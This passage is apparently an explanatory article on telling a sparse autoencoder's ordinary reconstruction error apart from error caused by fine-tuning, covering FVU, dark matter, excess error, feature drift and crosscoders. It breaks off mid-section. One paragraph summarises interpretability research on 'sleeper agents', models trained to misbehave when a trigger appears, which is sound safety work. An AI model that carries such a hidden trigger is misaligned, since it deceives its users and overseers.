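# Separating a sparse autoencoder's ordinary error from error caused by fine-tuning

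## What a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study a language model's internal activity. It approximates each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands or millions, and people can often attach a meaning to individual directions. The sum leaves out part of every vector. This missing part becomes hard to interpret when the autoencoder was trained on one model and the vectors come from another. Usually the first is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the second is a version of it that a developer has trained further, or fine-tuned, for instance to follow instructions. The autoencoder typically explains less of the fine-tuned model. Researchers must then decide whether the unexplained part includes something that fine-tuning added, or whether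 the autoencoder already missed that much of the base model.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied an existing SAE, trained on the base version of the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, to the instruction-tuned version. The SAE explained about half of the variance over 549 test items. The researchers judged this marginal and based their claims about particular features on a separate experiment that intervened on the model directly. That was a sensible way to validate those features, but it doesn't show what the other half of the variance contains. If the SAE explains 80% of the variance in the base model on the same items, it fits the instruction-tuned model less well, but if it explains only half there too, there is no shortfall to account for.

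### Activations, features and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) concerns the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. In Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model often used in this literature, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and passes through 26 layers. An SAE normally handles one layer and one token position at a time.

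The case for using SAEs rests on two hypotheses, both set out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applies SAEs to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents meaningful concepts, or features, as directions in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks use almost-orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Superposition would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But if only a few features are active on any given token, an algorithm that looks for sparse combinations might recover the underlying directions.

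A sparse autoencoder may recover a model's features imperfectly, so the entries it learns need their own name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call them latents in *Gemma Scope 2*, and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model is thought to represent. A latent may match a feature, blend several, or match none.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights and therefore its activations, even on identical text. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. The low-rank adapter (LoRA), a very common method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. The model then uses $W + BA$. For a square matrix with 2,304 rows and a rank of 16, the correction has about 74,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 5.3 million in $W$. The correction can change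 that matrix's output along at most 16 directions, but later nonlinear layers can spread the effect more widely.

The source model is the one whose activations the SAE was trained on, usually a base model. The target model is the fine-tuned version of that model, to which the same SAE is applied unchanged.

### From activation to reconstruction

An SAE has two parts. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ dimensions, the encoder computes

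$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

and the decoder then computes the reconstruction

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The vector $f(x)$ has one entry per latent, and there are far more latents than dimensions. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all entries to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one latent, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is that latent's activation on the token. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted sum of a few columns plus a constant vector. The directions and the encoder that selects among them make up the dictionary.

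Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The early ones set negative values to zero (a ReLU) and penalise the sum of the latent activations, which has the side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the shrinkage with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, discards the rest and needs no penalty. JumpReLU dictionaries, the kind in Google's Gemma Scope releases, learn a threshold for each latent and penalise the number of latents that exceed it.

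### Measuring what is left over

The reconstruction error is the vector $e = x - \hat{x}$, so two models can have errors of the same length that point in different directions.

The usual summary of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over tokens and $\mu$ is the mean activation. It is one minus the explained variance, for which *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the formula. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a dictionary that does no better than always predicting the mean scores 1. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million. The denominator needs checking before anyone compares figures across papers. Zaher,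 Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, for example, divide by the squared length of the activation itself, which usually gives a smaller number because it counts the mean as something explained.

An FVU also means little without $L_0$, the average number of latents active per token, because a dictionary that can use more latents will reconstruct better. A TopK dictionary has the same $L_0$ on any model, but the $L_0$ of a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary can rise or fall on a target model along with its error.

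These three quantities weight all variance equally, though the model may hardly use some of it. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers splice the reconstruction into the model. They replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer, run the remaining layers, and record the increase in next-token prediction loss. Many papers convert this increase into a percentage of "loss recovered", in which 0% corresponds to replacing the activation with zeros. This percentage can make a dictionary look better than it is, so the raw increase in loss is safer to report. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct had a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the activation zeroed. On that scale, a splice that raised the loss by 0.10 would still recover 98.8%. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their largest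 dictionary, which recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4. With its reconstructions spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Why the error never reaches zero

Part of the error comes from the dictionary's limited size. Chris Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a dictionary with 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. He guessed that there were a hundred or more such places per neighbourhood, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary held. Most of these features would be very rare in the training text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary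 with a billion entries.

Sparsity also contributes to the error. With $k$ latents active on a token, the reconstruction can vary along only $k$ directions, and anything outside them becomes error. Allowing more active latents would shrink the error, but as $k$ approaches the number of activation dimensions, the reconstruction becomes trivial and the latents stop being informative.

Some of a dictionary's error also depends on the text it was trained on. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries trained on text from a single domain explained roughly 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries at the same sparsity. This matters for fine-tuned models because people tend to study them on chat transcripts or specialised prompts that may have been scarce in the dictionary's training data.

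All of this might suggest that a wide enough dictionary, trained on enough text, would bring the error as low as anyone liked. The best-known scaling study points the other way. Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on models of the GPT-4 family and fitted the normalised error, which is the FVU, as a function of the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$:

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-s} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}, \qquad s = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k.$$

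The first term falls slowly as the dictionary widens. At $k = 32$ it is proportional to $n^{-0.16}$, so halving it requires a dictionary about seventy times as wide. The second term does not depend on $n$, so it sets a floor on the FVU of about 0.20 when 32 latents are active and 0.18 when 100 are. At 16 million latents, the width of their largest dictionary, the formula gives an FVU of about 0.30 for $k = 32$, and the floor makes up two-thirds of it.

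It is less clear how literally to take the floor. Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be one. They kept the constant that represents it because it improved the fit substantially, and suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse directions capture badly. They fitted the formula at one depth, five-sixths of the way through the network, and only for small $k$. They also point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with a single active latent per token, by having an entry for every possible vector, but would be useless for interpretation. The constant is best read as an extrapolation from the dictionaries that people know how to train, not as proof that no dictionary could capture the remainder.

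Zaher and colleagues tested the law on 844 published dictionaries covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They could fit a floor at only six of those layers, because the release has just two widths at the others. Within each model, the floor was higher at layers where the activations lie on a more curved, higher-dimensional surface. Their proposed explanation is that a combination of a few fixed directions is flat, and a flat patch departs further from a curved surface with distance. In a controlled test on 150 synthetic surfaces, curvature predicted the error left at the largest width better than dimension did, and dictionaries reconstructed the exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly. Six layers provide little evidence about real models, and the researchers leave open whether the floor would remain at unlimited width. They have stronger evidence that error varies by layer. It rose to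 a peak in the middle of the network, dipped, and climbed sharply at the last layers, so no single normal level of error would serve as a baseline for a whole model.

### Dark matter

Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter", but they define the term differently. It goes back at least to Olah's July 2024 note, where it refers to features too rare for a dictionary to resolve. Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves, though much of the sky may stay out of reach. Muhamed and colleagues also use the term for rare features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to all the variance in the activations that a dictionary fails to explain, whatever the cause. They cite Gao and colleagues' floor as a motivation, since it implies that larger dictionaries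 might still leave some of this variance unexplained, and they show that a linear function of the activation can predict a good part of the unexplained variance.

Rare features that a dictionary misses would be dark matter in both senses, but noise or curvature would count only in the second. The second sense is more useful for comparing two models because anyone can measure unexplained variance, while nobody can count features that no dictionary has found. In this sense, dark matter is what a dictionary leaves unexplained on its own source model, before any fine-tuning.

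### Why people reuse dictionaries

Training a new dictionary on every fine-tuned model would avoid the problem. The main obstacle is the expense. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute on the first Gemma Scope suite as on training Gemma 2 9B itself, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations in the process. Popular base models have many fine-tuned versions, and Kissane and colleagues note that training a new suite for each may be prohibitively expensive. To save compute, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transfer SAE weights from a small model to a larger one in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

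A middle course is to start from the base model's dictionary and train it a little more on the fine-tuned model. McDougall and colleagues made all their dictionaries for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models this way. Kissane and colleagues needed only 5 million tokens for this extra training, compared with 800 million for a dictionary trained from scratch.

Reusing a dictionary also has a scientific advantage that would remain even if training a new one took little compute. With one fixed dictionary, latent number 5,000 has the same direction in both models, so a researcher can test directly whether fine-tuning changed when it is active. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to compare six base models with their chat versions. Latents in two separately trained dictionaries don't correspond in this way, and even brief retraining can shift their directions. However,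 a fixed dictionary can't learn a direction that fine-tuning introduced. Any such direction that the existing latents cannot express ends up in the reconstruction error, mixed with the dark matter that was already there.

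## What it means for fine-tuning to cause an error

To isolate the part of fine-tuning's effect that a dictionary misses, a researcher can run both models on the same tokens, take the activation at the same layer and position in each, and apply the same dictionary to both. Let $x_S$ and $x_T$ be the source and target activations, $\hat{x}_S$ and $\hat{x}_T$ their reconstructions, and $e_S$ and $e_T$ the errors. The excess error is the target's error minus the source's:

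$$\Delta e = e_T - e_S = (x_T - \hat{x}_T) - (x_S - \hat{x}_S) = (x_T - x_S) - (\hat{x}_T - \hat{x}_S).$$

The last step only regroups the terms, so the identity holds for any dictionary. The excess error equals the change in the activation minus the change in the reconstruction, so it is the part of the model's change that the dictionary does not capture. Dark matter that is identical in the two models cancels out.

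Excess error can arise in two ways. The activation may change while the reconstruction stays the same, or the reconstruction may change a lot while the activation hardly changes. Only the first case, where the reconstruction changes too little, suggests that the target model contains something the dictionary lacks.

Lengths don't subtract as simply as vectors do. The squared length of the target's error is

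$$\lVert e_T \rVert^2 = \lVert e_S \rVert^2 + 2\, e_S \cdot \Delta e + \lVert \Delta e \rVert^2.$$

The middle term is negative when the excess error points against the source's error. The target's error can then stay the same length or shrink even when the dictionary misses much of the change. For example, if the error changes from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), its length stays at 0.5, but the excess error has length 0.71. Two models with the same FVU may therefore have a large excess error between them.

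The two runs differ only in the models' weights, so fine-tuning causes the excess error in the sense that there would be none without it. The content of the fine-tuning data may not have mattered, though, because further training on almost anything moves the activations. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, where they trained models for five generations on text that the previous generation had written. They also trained a control on real text, from the same starting model and with the same number of tokens and steps, and attributed only the difference from the control to the synthetic text.

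They also analysed what a frozen dictionary costs. As a simplified stand-in for an SAE, they used a linear autoencoder, which projects activations onto the best subspace of a fixed dimension. Their "staleness penalty" is the frozen autoencoder's average squared error on the changed model, minus the error of one ideally adapted to that model. With $L$ for average squared error, the rise from source to target then splits in two:

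$$L_T^{\text{frozen}} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_T^{\text{frozen}} - L_T^{\text{adapted}})}_{\text{staleness penalty}} + \underbrace{(L_T^{\text{adapted}} - L_S)}_{\text{change in difficulty}}.$$

Fine-tuning can raise the error without adding a feature to the model. If it doubled the length of every activation, the best subspace would not change, and the whole rise in error would be a change in difficulty. If it rotated the entire activation space, the target would be exactly as easy to reconstruct as the source, so the whole rise would be staleness.

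### Six causes

Most researchers are looking for error caused by a new direction. In this case, fine-tuning leads the model to represent a property of the input that it did not represent before, along a direction that the dictionary's latents cannot express.

Fine-tuning can also increase an existing error. This happens when the source model already had a feature that the dictionary has no latent for, and the target model uses that feature more. Such features are probably common, since experiments by Engels and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAE error consists partly of features the dictionary has not yet learned. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They used a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once, and examined the latents that seemed to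 belong only to the chat model. Some of these were also present in the base model's reconstruction error, at up to about half the strength they had in the chat model.

In feature drift, the target model activates an existing feature on different tokens or with a different strength. Galichin and colleagues argue that this happens in chat models. A dictionary that has a latent for the feature can express the change, so drift alone adds no excess error. Drift may still add error indirectly, because if fine-tuning makes more features active at once than a TopK dictionary allows, the surplus becomes error.

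Fine-tuning may make the whole activation larger. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat model, and Galichin and colleagues rescaled each model's activations separately before comparing them in pairs. If a dictionary behaved linearly, its error would grow by the same factor as the activation. But a larger activation can push extra latents over the thresholds in a JumpReLU dictionary, which may change more than the reconstruction's size.

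An encoder can also misfire on activations unlike those it was trained on. Kissane and colleagues found that activations of unusually large norm, such as those on the token that marks the start of a text, caused cascading errors even though they made up less than 1% of the total. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project report, describes a more extreme case, in which a dictionary for the first-generation Gemma 2B was applied to a version fine-tuned on Python code. On the same text, explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27, an FVU of 11.27. Missing features would not normally raise FVU this far, because even if no latents activated, the reconstruction would be the dictionary's constant vector, which gives an FVU of about 1 as long as it is near the target's mean. Either the mean had moved a long way or the reconstruction included vectors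 that did not belong there. The share of latents that never fired also dropped from 48.1% to 0.1%, and fine-tuning is unlikely to have revived nearly 8,000 features at once. But in a sample of 100 of these latents, no activation exceeded 1.1, so they may have contributed little to the error.

Misfires also make changes in the latents harder to interpret. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used a frozen dictionary to compare the model before and after. In the worst case, the raw activations at layer 22 kept a cosine similarity of 0.960 with their old values, while the similarity of the latents fell to 0.557. Chopra reasons that because the dictionary is frozen, any change in the latents reflects a genuine shift in the model. Freezing rules out a change in the dictionary, but the dictionary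 can still misrepresent the activations. A latent near its threshold can switch off after a tiny change, and when two latents have nearly parallel directions, one can replace the other with little effect on the reconstruction. The raw activations also changed more than the cosine of 0.960 might suggest, since two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28% of their length.

The remaining cause is a difference in the text rather than in the model. The definition of excess error excludes it by requiring identical tokens, but many comparisons do not meet that requirement. For example, when Galichin and colleagues looked for latents that respond to harmful requests, the chat model read the requests in its chat template, while the base model, which has no template, read them in a plain format. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, shows how much text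 can matter. They studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, by training a dictionary further on the altered model and its data and looking for latents whose directions had changed. Claude flagged 12% of the most-changed latents as related to the trigger behaviour. When the researchers substituted an ordinary pretrained model and kept the data, Claude flagged 17%. The latents flagged with the ordinary model mostly fired on single words and did not produce the behaviour when the researchers activated them artificially, but a search based on top examples alone would have counted them as successes.

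Everyone would call a new direction a new feature, and nobody should use that term for growth, a misfire or different text. Researchers disagree about amplified gaps and feature drift. An amplified gap is a direction that the dictionary lacks but the model already had before fine-tuning. In feature drift, the directions are old but the inputs that activate them have changed, so someone who identifies a feature by those inputs could fairly call the result a new feature.

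### An example with four coordinates

Suppose activations have four coordinates, and the dictionary reconstructs the first two perfectly and returns zero for the other two. On one token, the source activation is (3, 0, 0.5, 0). The reconstruction is (3, 0, 0, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 0.5, 0), which has length 0.5. Each row below applies one possible effect of fine-tuning to the same token.

| Change | Target activation | Reconstruction | Length of error | Excess error |
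|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth by a factor of 1.2 | (3.6, 0, 0.6, 0) | (3.6, 0, 0, 0) | 0.60 | (0, 0, 0.1, 0) |
| Feature drift | (0, 3, 0.5, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 0.50 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Amplified old gap | (3, 0, 1.5, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1.50 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| New direction | (3, 0, 0.5, 2) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 2.06 | (0, 0, 0, 2) |
| Encoder misfire | (3, 0, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1.12 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

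A fixed encoder always gives the same output for the same input, so for the misfire to occur, the target activation must differ from the source's by an amount too small to show in the table. Suppose two latents both point along coordinate 1, with activations of 2 and 1, and the weaker one is barely over its threshold. A tiny change in the input can then switch off the weaker latent, which shortens the reconstruction by a third.

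Feature drift does not change the error, even though the model has swapped one feature for another. The other cases all make the error longer, and their order in the table depends only on the numbers chosen. A new direction with a strength of 1.41 instead of 2 would give an error of length 1.50, the same as the amplified gap. An old gap that grew from 0.5 to 1.12 would give an error as long as the misfire's. These cases therefore can't be told apart by the length of the error alone.

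The direction of the excess error is more informative. For the new direction, the excess error is perpendicular to the source's error. For the amplified gap, it is parallel to the source's error, and for the misfire, it lies along a coordinate that the dictionary is supposed to cover. Growth also gives a parallel excess error, but the explained coordinate grows too, so the ratio of the error's length to the activation's length stays at 0.16. No such check can identify a difference caused by using different text. The source model itself might produce (3, 0, 1.5, 0) on another token, so a comparison across texts would show an amplified gap even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

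A real dictionary has tens of thousands of latents in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so some combination of them can usually reach any point, and no direction lies strictly outside the dictionary. But sparsity and the encoder limit what the dictionary expresses on a given token. It may approximate part of a new direction with unrelated latents, so that some of the new feature ends up in the reconstruction and the excess error understates the feature.

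A small excess error doesn't show that the latents have kept their meaning either. In the example, the model could swap the roles of coordinates 1 and 2, or blend them, and the error would stay at 0.5. Gupte and colleagues prove more generally that, for their linear autoencoder, rotating the latents within the subspace they span leaves every reconstruction unchanged but can spread one latent's information over many. They saw a similar effect when they retrained SAEs on the later generations of the small model Pythia-160M. Reconstruction largely recovered, but classifiers restricted to the few most useful latents still performed worse than on the control.

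### A feature that rotates

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a direction that seems to have turned during fine-tuning. The paper studies backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for reasoning. Ward and colleagues computed one direction from the base model's activations and another from the reasoning model's, using the same reasoning traces. For each, they averaged activations from about ten tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but adding them to the base model did not. Ward and colleagues conclude that both directions capture the same representation.

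A cosine of 0.74 is an angle of about 42 degrees. A dictionary with a latent for the base direction and no others nearby would miss 45% of the squared length of the turned direction. In the four-coordinate example, turning the feature on coordinate 1 by that angle towards coordinate 4 gives an activation of (2.22, 0, 0.5, 2.02) and an error of length 2.08, almost the same as the error for the new direction. The only visible difference is that coordinate 1 falls from 3 to 2.22, but a new feature that partly suppressed the old one would have the same effect.

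If the feature turns all the way, to (0, 0, 0.5, 3), the activation is the same as if the model had lost the old feature and gained an unrelated one. Taras Kutsyk, one of the researchers behind the Gemma 2B project, made this point in reply to a reader who wanted to use silent latents to find features that the fine-tuned model no longer has. A latent may be silent because its feature has changed direction or because the feature is gone, and one dictionary isn't enough to tell which. Kutsyk proposed training a second dictionary on the target model and matching latents by the tokens that activate them. A latent with no match in the base model's dictionary would then be new, provided that the base model's dictionary had recovered every feature the base model has. Kutsyk called that a pretty strong assumption. It is false for any dictionary available today, because every known dictionary leaves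 so much dark matter.

The matching method implies a criterion for when two features are the same. If features are identified by the inputs they respond to, a rotated feature is still the same feature because its inputs haven't changed, but it counts as new if features are identified by direction. Feature drift gives the opposite results, because the direction stays the same while the inputs change. Whether a feature is new therefore depends on which criterion a researcher picks. Defining a feature as a property that the model represents supports identifying it by its inputs.

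A criterion based on direction also needs a cut-off, and researchers don't use a consistent one. Bricken and colleagues selected latents whose cosine similarity with their earlier direction had fallen below 0.7. Lindsey and colleagues (2024), who introduced crosscoders in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found a few thousand shared latents whose directions in the base and fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet had very low or negative correlation. They suspected that these latents represented old concepts that the fine-tuned model used in a new way.

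In the extreme case, the whole activation space rotates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that independently trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. A single matrix, fitted on one batch of activations, can transfer an SAE's dictionary from one model to another. Without that matrix, a frozen dictionary would fail on nearly everything, even though no feature had changed. Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning could cause the same kind of drift without any important difference. Chopra's experiments found raw cosines above 0.96, which make a large rotation unlikely there. The average was only 0.67 in the project on Gemma 2B, so it is worth checking for a global change of coordinates before looking for new features in its error.

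### A rare feature that becomes common

Suppose the source model has a feature for some obscure drug interaction, active on one in a billion tokens of ordinary text. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a dictionary would need roughly a billion latents to include one for this feature, so the dictionary in use has none. A developer then fine-tunes the model on medical records. If the feature is now common only because the model processes more medical text, comparing the two models on identical tokens will show no excess error. But fine-tuning may also make the target model activate the feature on tokens where the source model did not, such as any mention of the drug. On those tokens, only the target's error has a component along the feature's direction, which is the same pattern as the new direction in the table.

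If a feature is a property that the model represents, this one existed before fine-tuning. To show that, a researcher would have to find text on which the source model uses the same direction for the same property. If such text accounts for one token in a billion, a 95% chance of seeing it once requires about three billion tokens. Finding it would refute the claim that the feature is new, but a failed search would only make the claim more plausible. Most comparisons use far less text than that, so they can usually support only the conclusion "not found in the source model".

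### New or repurposed

Much of the literature leans towards the view that fine-tuning repurposes what is already in the model. Galichin and colleagues argue that it recombines existing concepts, and suggest that monitoring how these concepts drift may be more informative than searching for new ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites many studies in which fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing circuits, though its own method is designed to find latents specific to the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues cite much of the same work but say conclusive evidence is still missing.

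Part of the disagreement comes from the tools. A dictionary trained on the base model can describe a change only as old latents in new contexts, so researchers who look only at its latents will find repurposing whether or not fine-tuning also did something else. A crosscoder can assign latents to one model alone, so it tends to describe the same change as new abstractions. Lindsey and colleagues draw this contrast and leave open when each approach gives the more natural description, though they suspect the crosscoder is preferable when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining.

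The backtracking result shows how both sides can be right about the same model. The direction already existed in the base model, so Ward and colleagues call it repurposed. Fine-tuning added a response to it in later layers. The reconstruction error at layer 10 depends only on what the model has written into the residual stream by that point, so a new behaviour of this kind need not produce any excess error there. It is also unclear what concept the direction originally represented. The direction was present on many tokens and did not track backtracking cleanly, so Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals behind the behaviour.

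Joint training doesn't resolve the dispute. Minder and colleagues list as a significant limitation that they cannot distinguish new latents from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted. This is hard because each crosscoder latent has a separate direction for each model but only one activation, which both models share. If the chat model starts using an old feature on different tokens, no single activation fits both models, and the crosscoder may give the feature a separate latent for each. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports a simulation that produced this effect. The researchers gave two artificial models the same features and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once appeared to be exclusive to one model.

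## Comparing the size of the error with the source model

Researchers usually test a reused dictionary by measuring its FVU on both the source model and the target model. The test takes little compute, needs no new dictionary, and clearly shows when a dictionary has stopped working. It is much worse at detecting a few new features, because a new component adds very little to the error's length.

### Setting up the comparison

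The comparison starts with the same tokens, layer and frozen dictionary for both models, as in the calculation of excess error. The tokens should include any template tokens that mark whose turn it is. The researcher then computes each model's FVU using that model's own mean and variance. If the source's variance were the denominator for both, a target whose activations and errors had only grown by 20% would seem to have 44% more error. A researcher who drops positions with extreme norms should drop the same positions from both models, or the two scores will come from different tokens.

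The choice of text also affects the score. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, separates three things that can vary: the language model, the dictionary's training data and the task. With the dictionary fixed, a researcher can vary the model and the test text separately, which gives four values of FVU:

| | Pretraining text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | $F_{S,p}$ | $F_{S,c}$ |
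| Target model | $F_{T,p}$ | $F_{T,c}$ |

The total rise, from the source model on familiar text to the target model on chat text, then splits into two steps:

$$F_{T,c} - F_{S,p} = \underbrace{(F_{S,c} - F_{S,p})}_{\text{effect of the text}} + \underbrace{(F_{T,c} - F_{S,c})}_{\text{effect of the model}}.$$

Only the model effect can include error caused by fine-tuning. The equation leaves out $F_{T,p}$, which shows whether this effect depends on the text. If fine-tuning changed the activations mainly in conversations, the model effect will be smaller on pretraining text.

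This design favors the source model because the dictionary was trained on its activations. Almost any change to those activations will raise the error, whether or not the model has learned something. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measures this for pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero without teaching it anything. A Gemma Scope dictionary had an FVU of 0.267 on the intact Gemma 2 2B. Removing 30% of the weights raised the FVU to 0.283 with the Wanda method and to 0.369 with the simpler method of removing the smallest weights. Removing half the weights with the simpler method raised it to 0.533.

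In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid favoring the source model by training one dictionary on pooled activations from a starting model and all its later checkpoints. They found that reinforcement learning on mathematics substantially changed only about ten latents in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and that the ones it strengthened mostly represented formatting. A pooled dictionary treats the models more equally, but it can also learn directions that training introduced, so its error no longer shows what a dictionary trained only on the source model would miss.

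### Six models and their chat versions

Galichin and colleagues varied the text and the model separately for six base models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, at layers about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through each model. The training data for each dictionary was 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a pretraining corpus. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured three of the four values in the table, leaving out the chat model on pretraining text.

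When the base model read chat text instead of pretraining text, FVU rose by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 points, so the text accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase. Comparing only the base model on pretraining text with the chat model on chat text would therefore have overstated the error caused by fine-tuning by a factor of roughly three.

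To see how well a dictionary could do on the chat models, Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries directly on those models with chat text. The transferred dictionaries' FVU on chat was about 9 points higher than these chat dictionaries' FVU, but only 7 to 8 points higher than their own FVU on the base models with pretraining text. The chat dictionaries must therefore have done slightly better on chat than the base dictionaries did on pretraining text. By Gupte and colleagues' split, the chat activations were no harder to reconstruct, and the whole rise in FVU was staleness.

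The 9-point gap is difficult to interpret. The chat dictionaries were trained on chat text as well as on the chat model's activations, so the gap mixes the two effects again. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat text would separate them, but the paper doesn't include one. The chat dictionaries were also trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the base dictionaries. More training would probably have improved them, raising the ceiling and widening the gap. *DLM-Scope* (2026) avoids this imbalance by training both dictionaries with identical settings. On the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, the two dictionaries performed almost identically except at the deepest layer tested.

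### When one direction dominates the variance

Reconstruction quality barely fell for the Qwen2.5 models in Galichin and colleagues' test. They attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data, which would make the text less different from that data and the chat model less different from the base model. That is plausible, but the way FVU weights variance could also explain the result.

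In many models, a few very large activation values put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. A dictionary can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and still do badly on everything else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

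where $w_1$ is the share of variance along the dominant direction. Their dictionaries for the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the rest unexplained. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced $w_1$ from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. At that share, a rise of 10 points in the unexplained part of everything else would raise the reported FVU by 0.03 points. Galichin and colleagues do not report the error outside the dominant direction, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

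A dominant direction can also distort the comparison between source and target. Delisle and Tan found a $w_1$ of 0.78 in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. If fine-tuning raised it to 0.85 while the dictionary still missed 30% of the remaining variance, the FVU would fall from 0.066 to 0.045, and the dictionary would appear to fit the target better than the source. Reporting the FVU both with and without the dominant direction guards against this.

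### Tokens on which the models differ most

A dictionary might transfer well simply because fine-tuning hardly changed the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million SlimPajama tokens through both versions of each model and kept those on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. In the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle one and 12.7% at the late one. On these tokens they computed an explained ratio and an intersection ratio:

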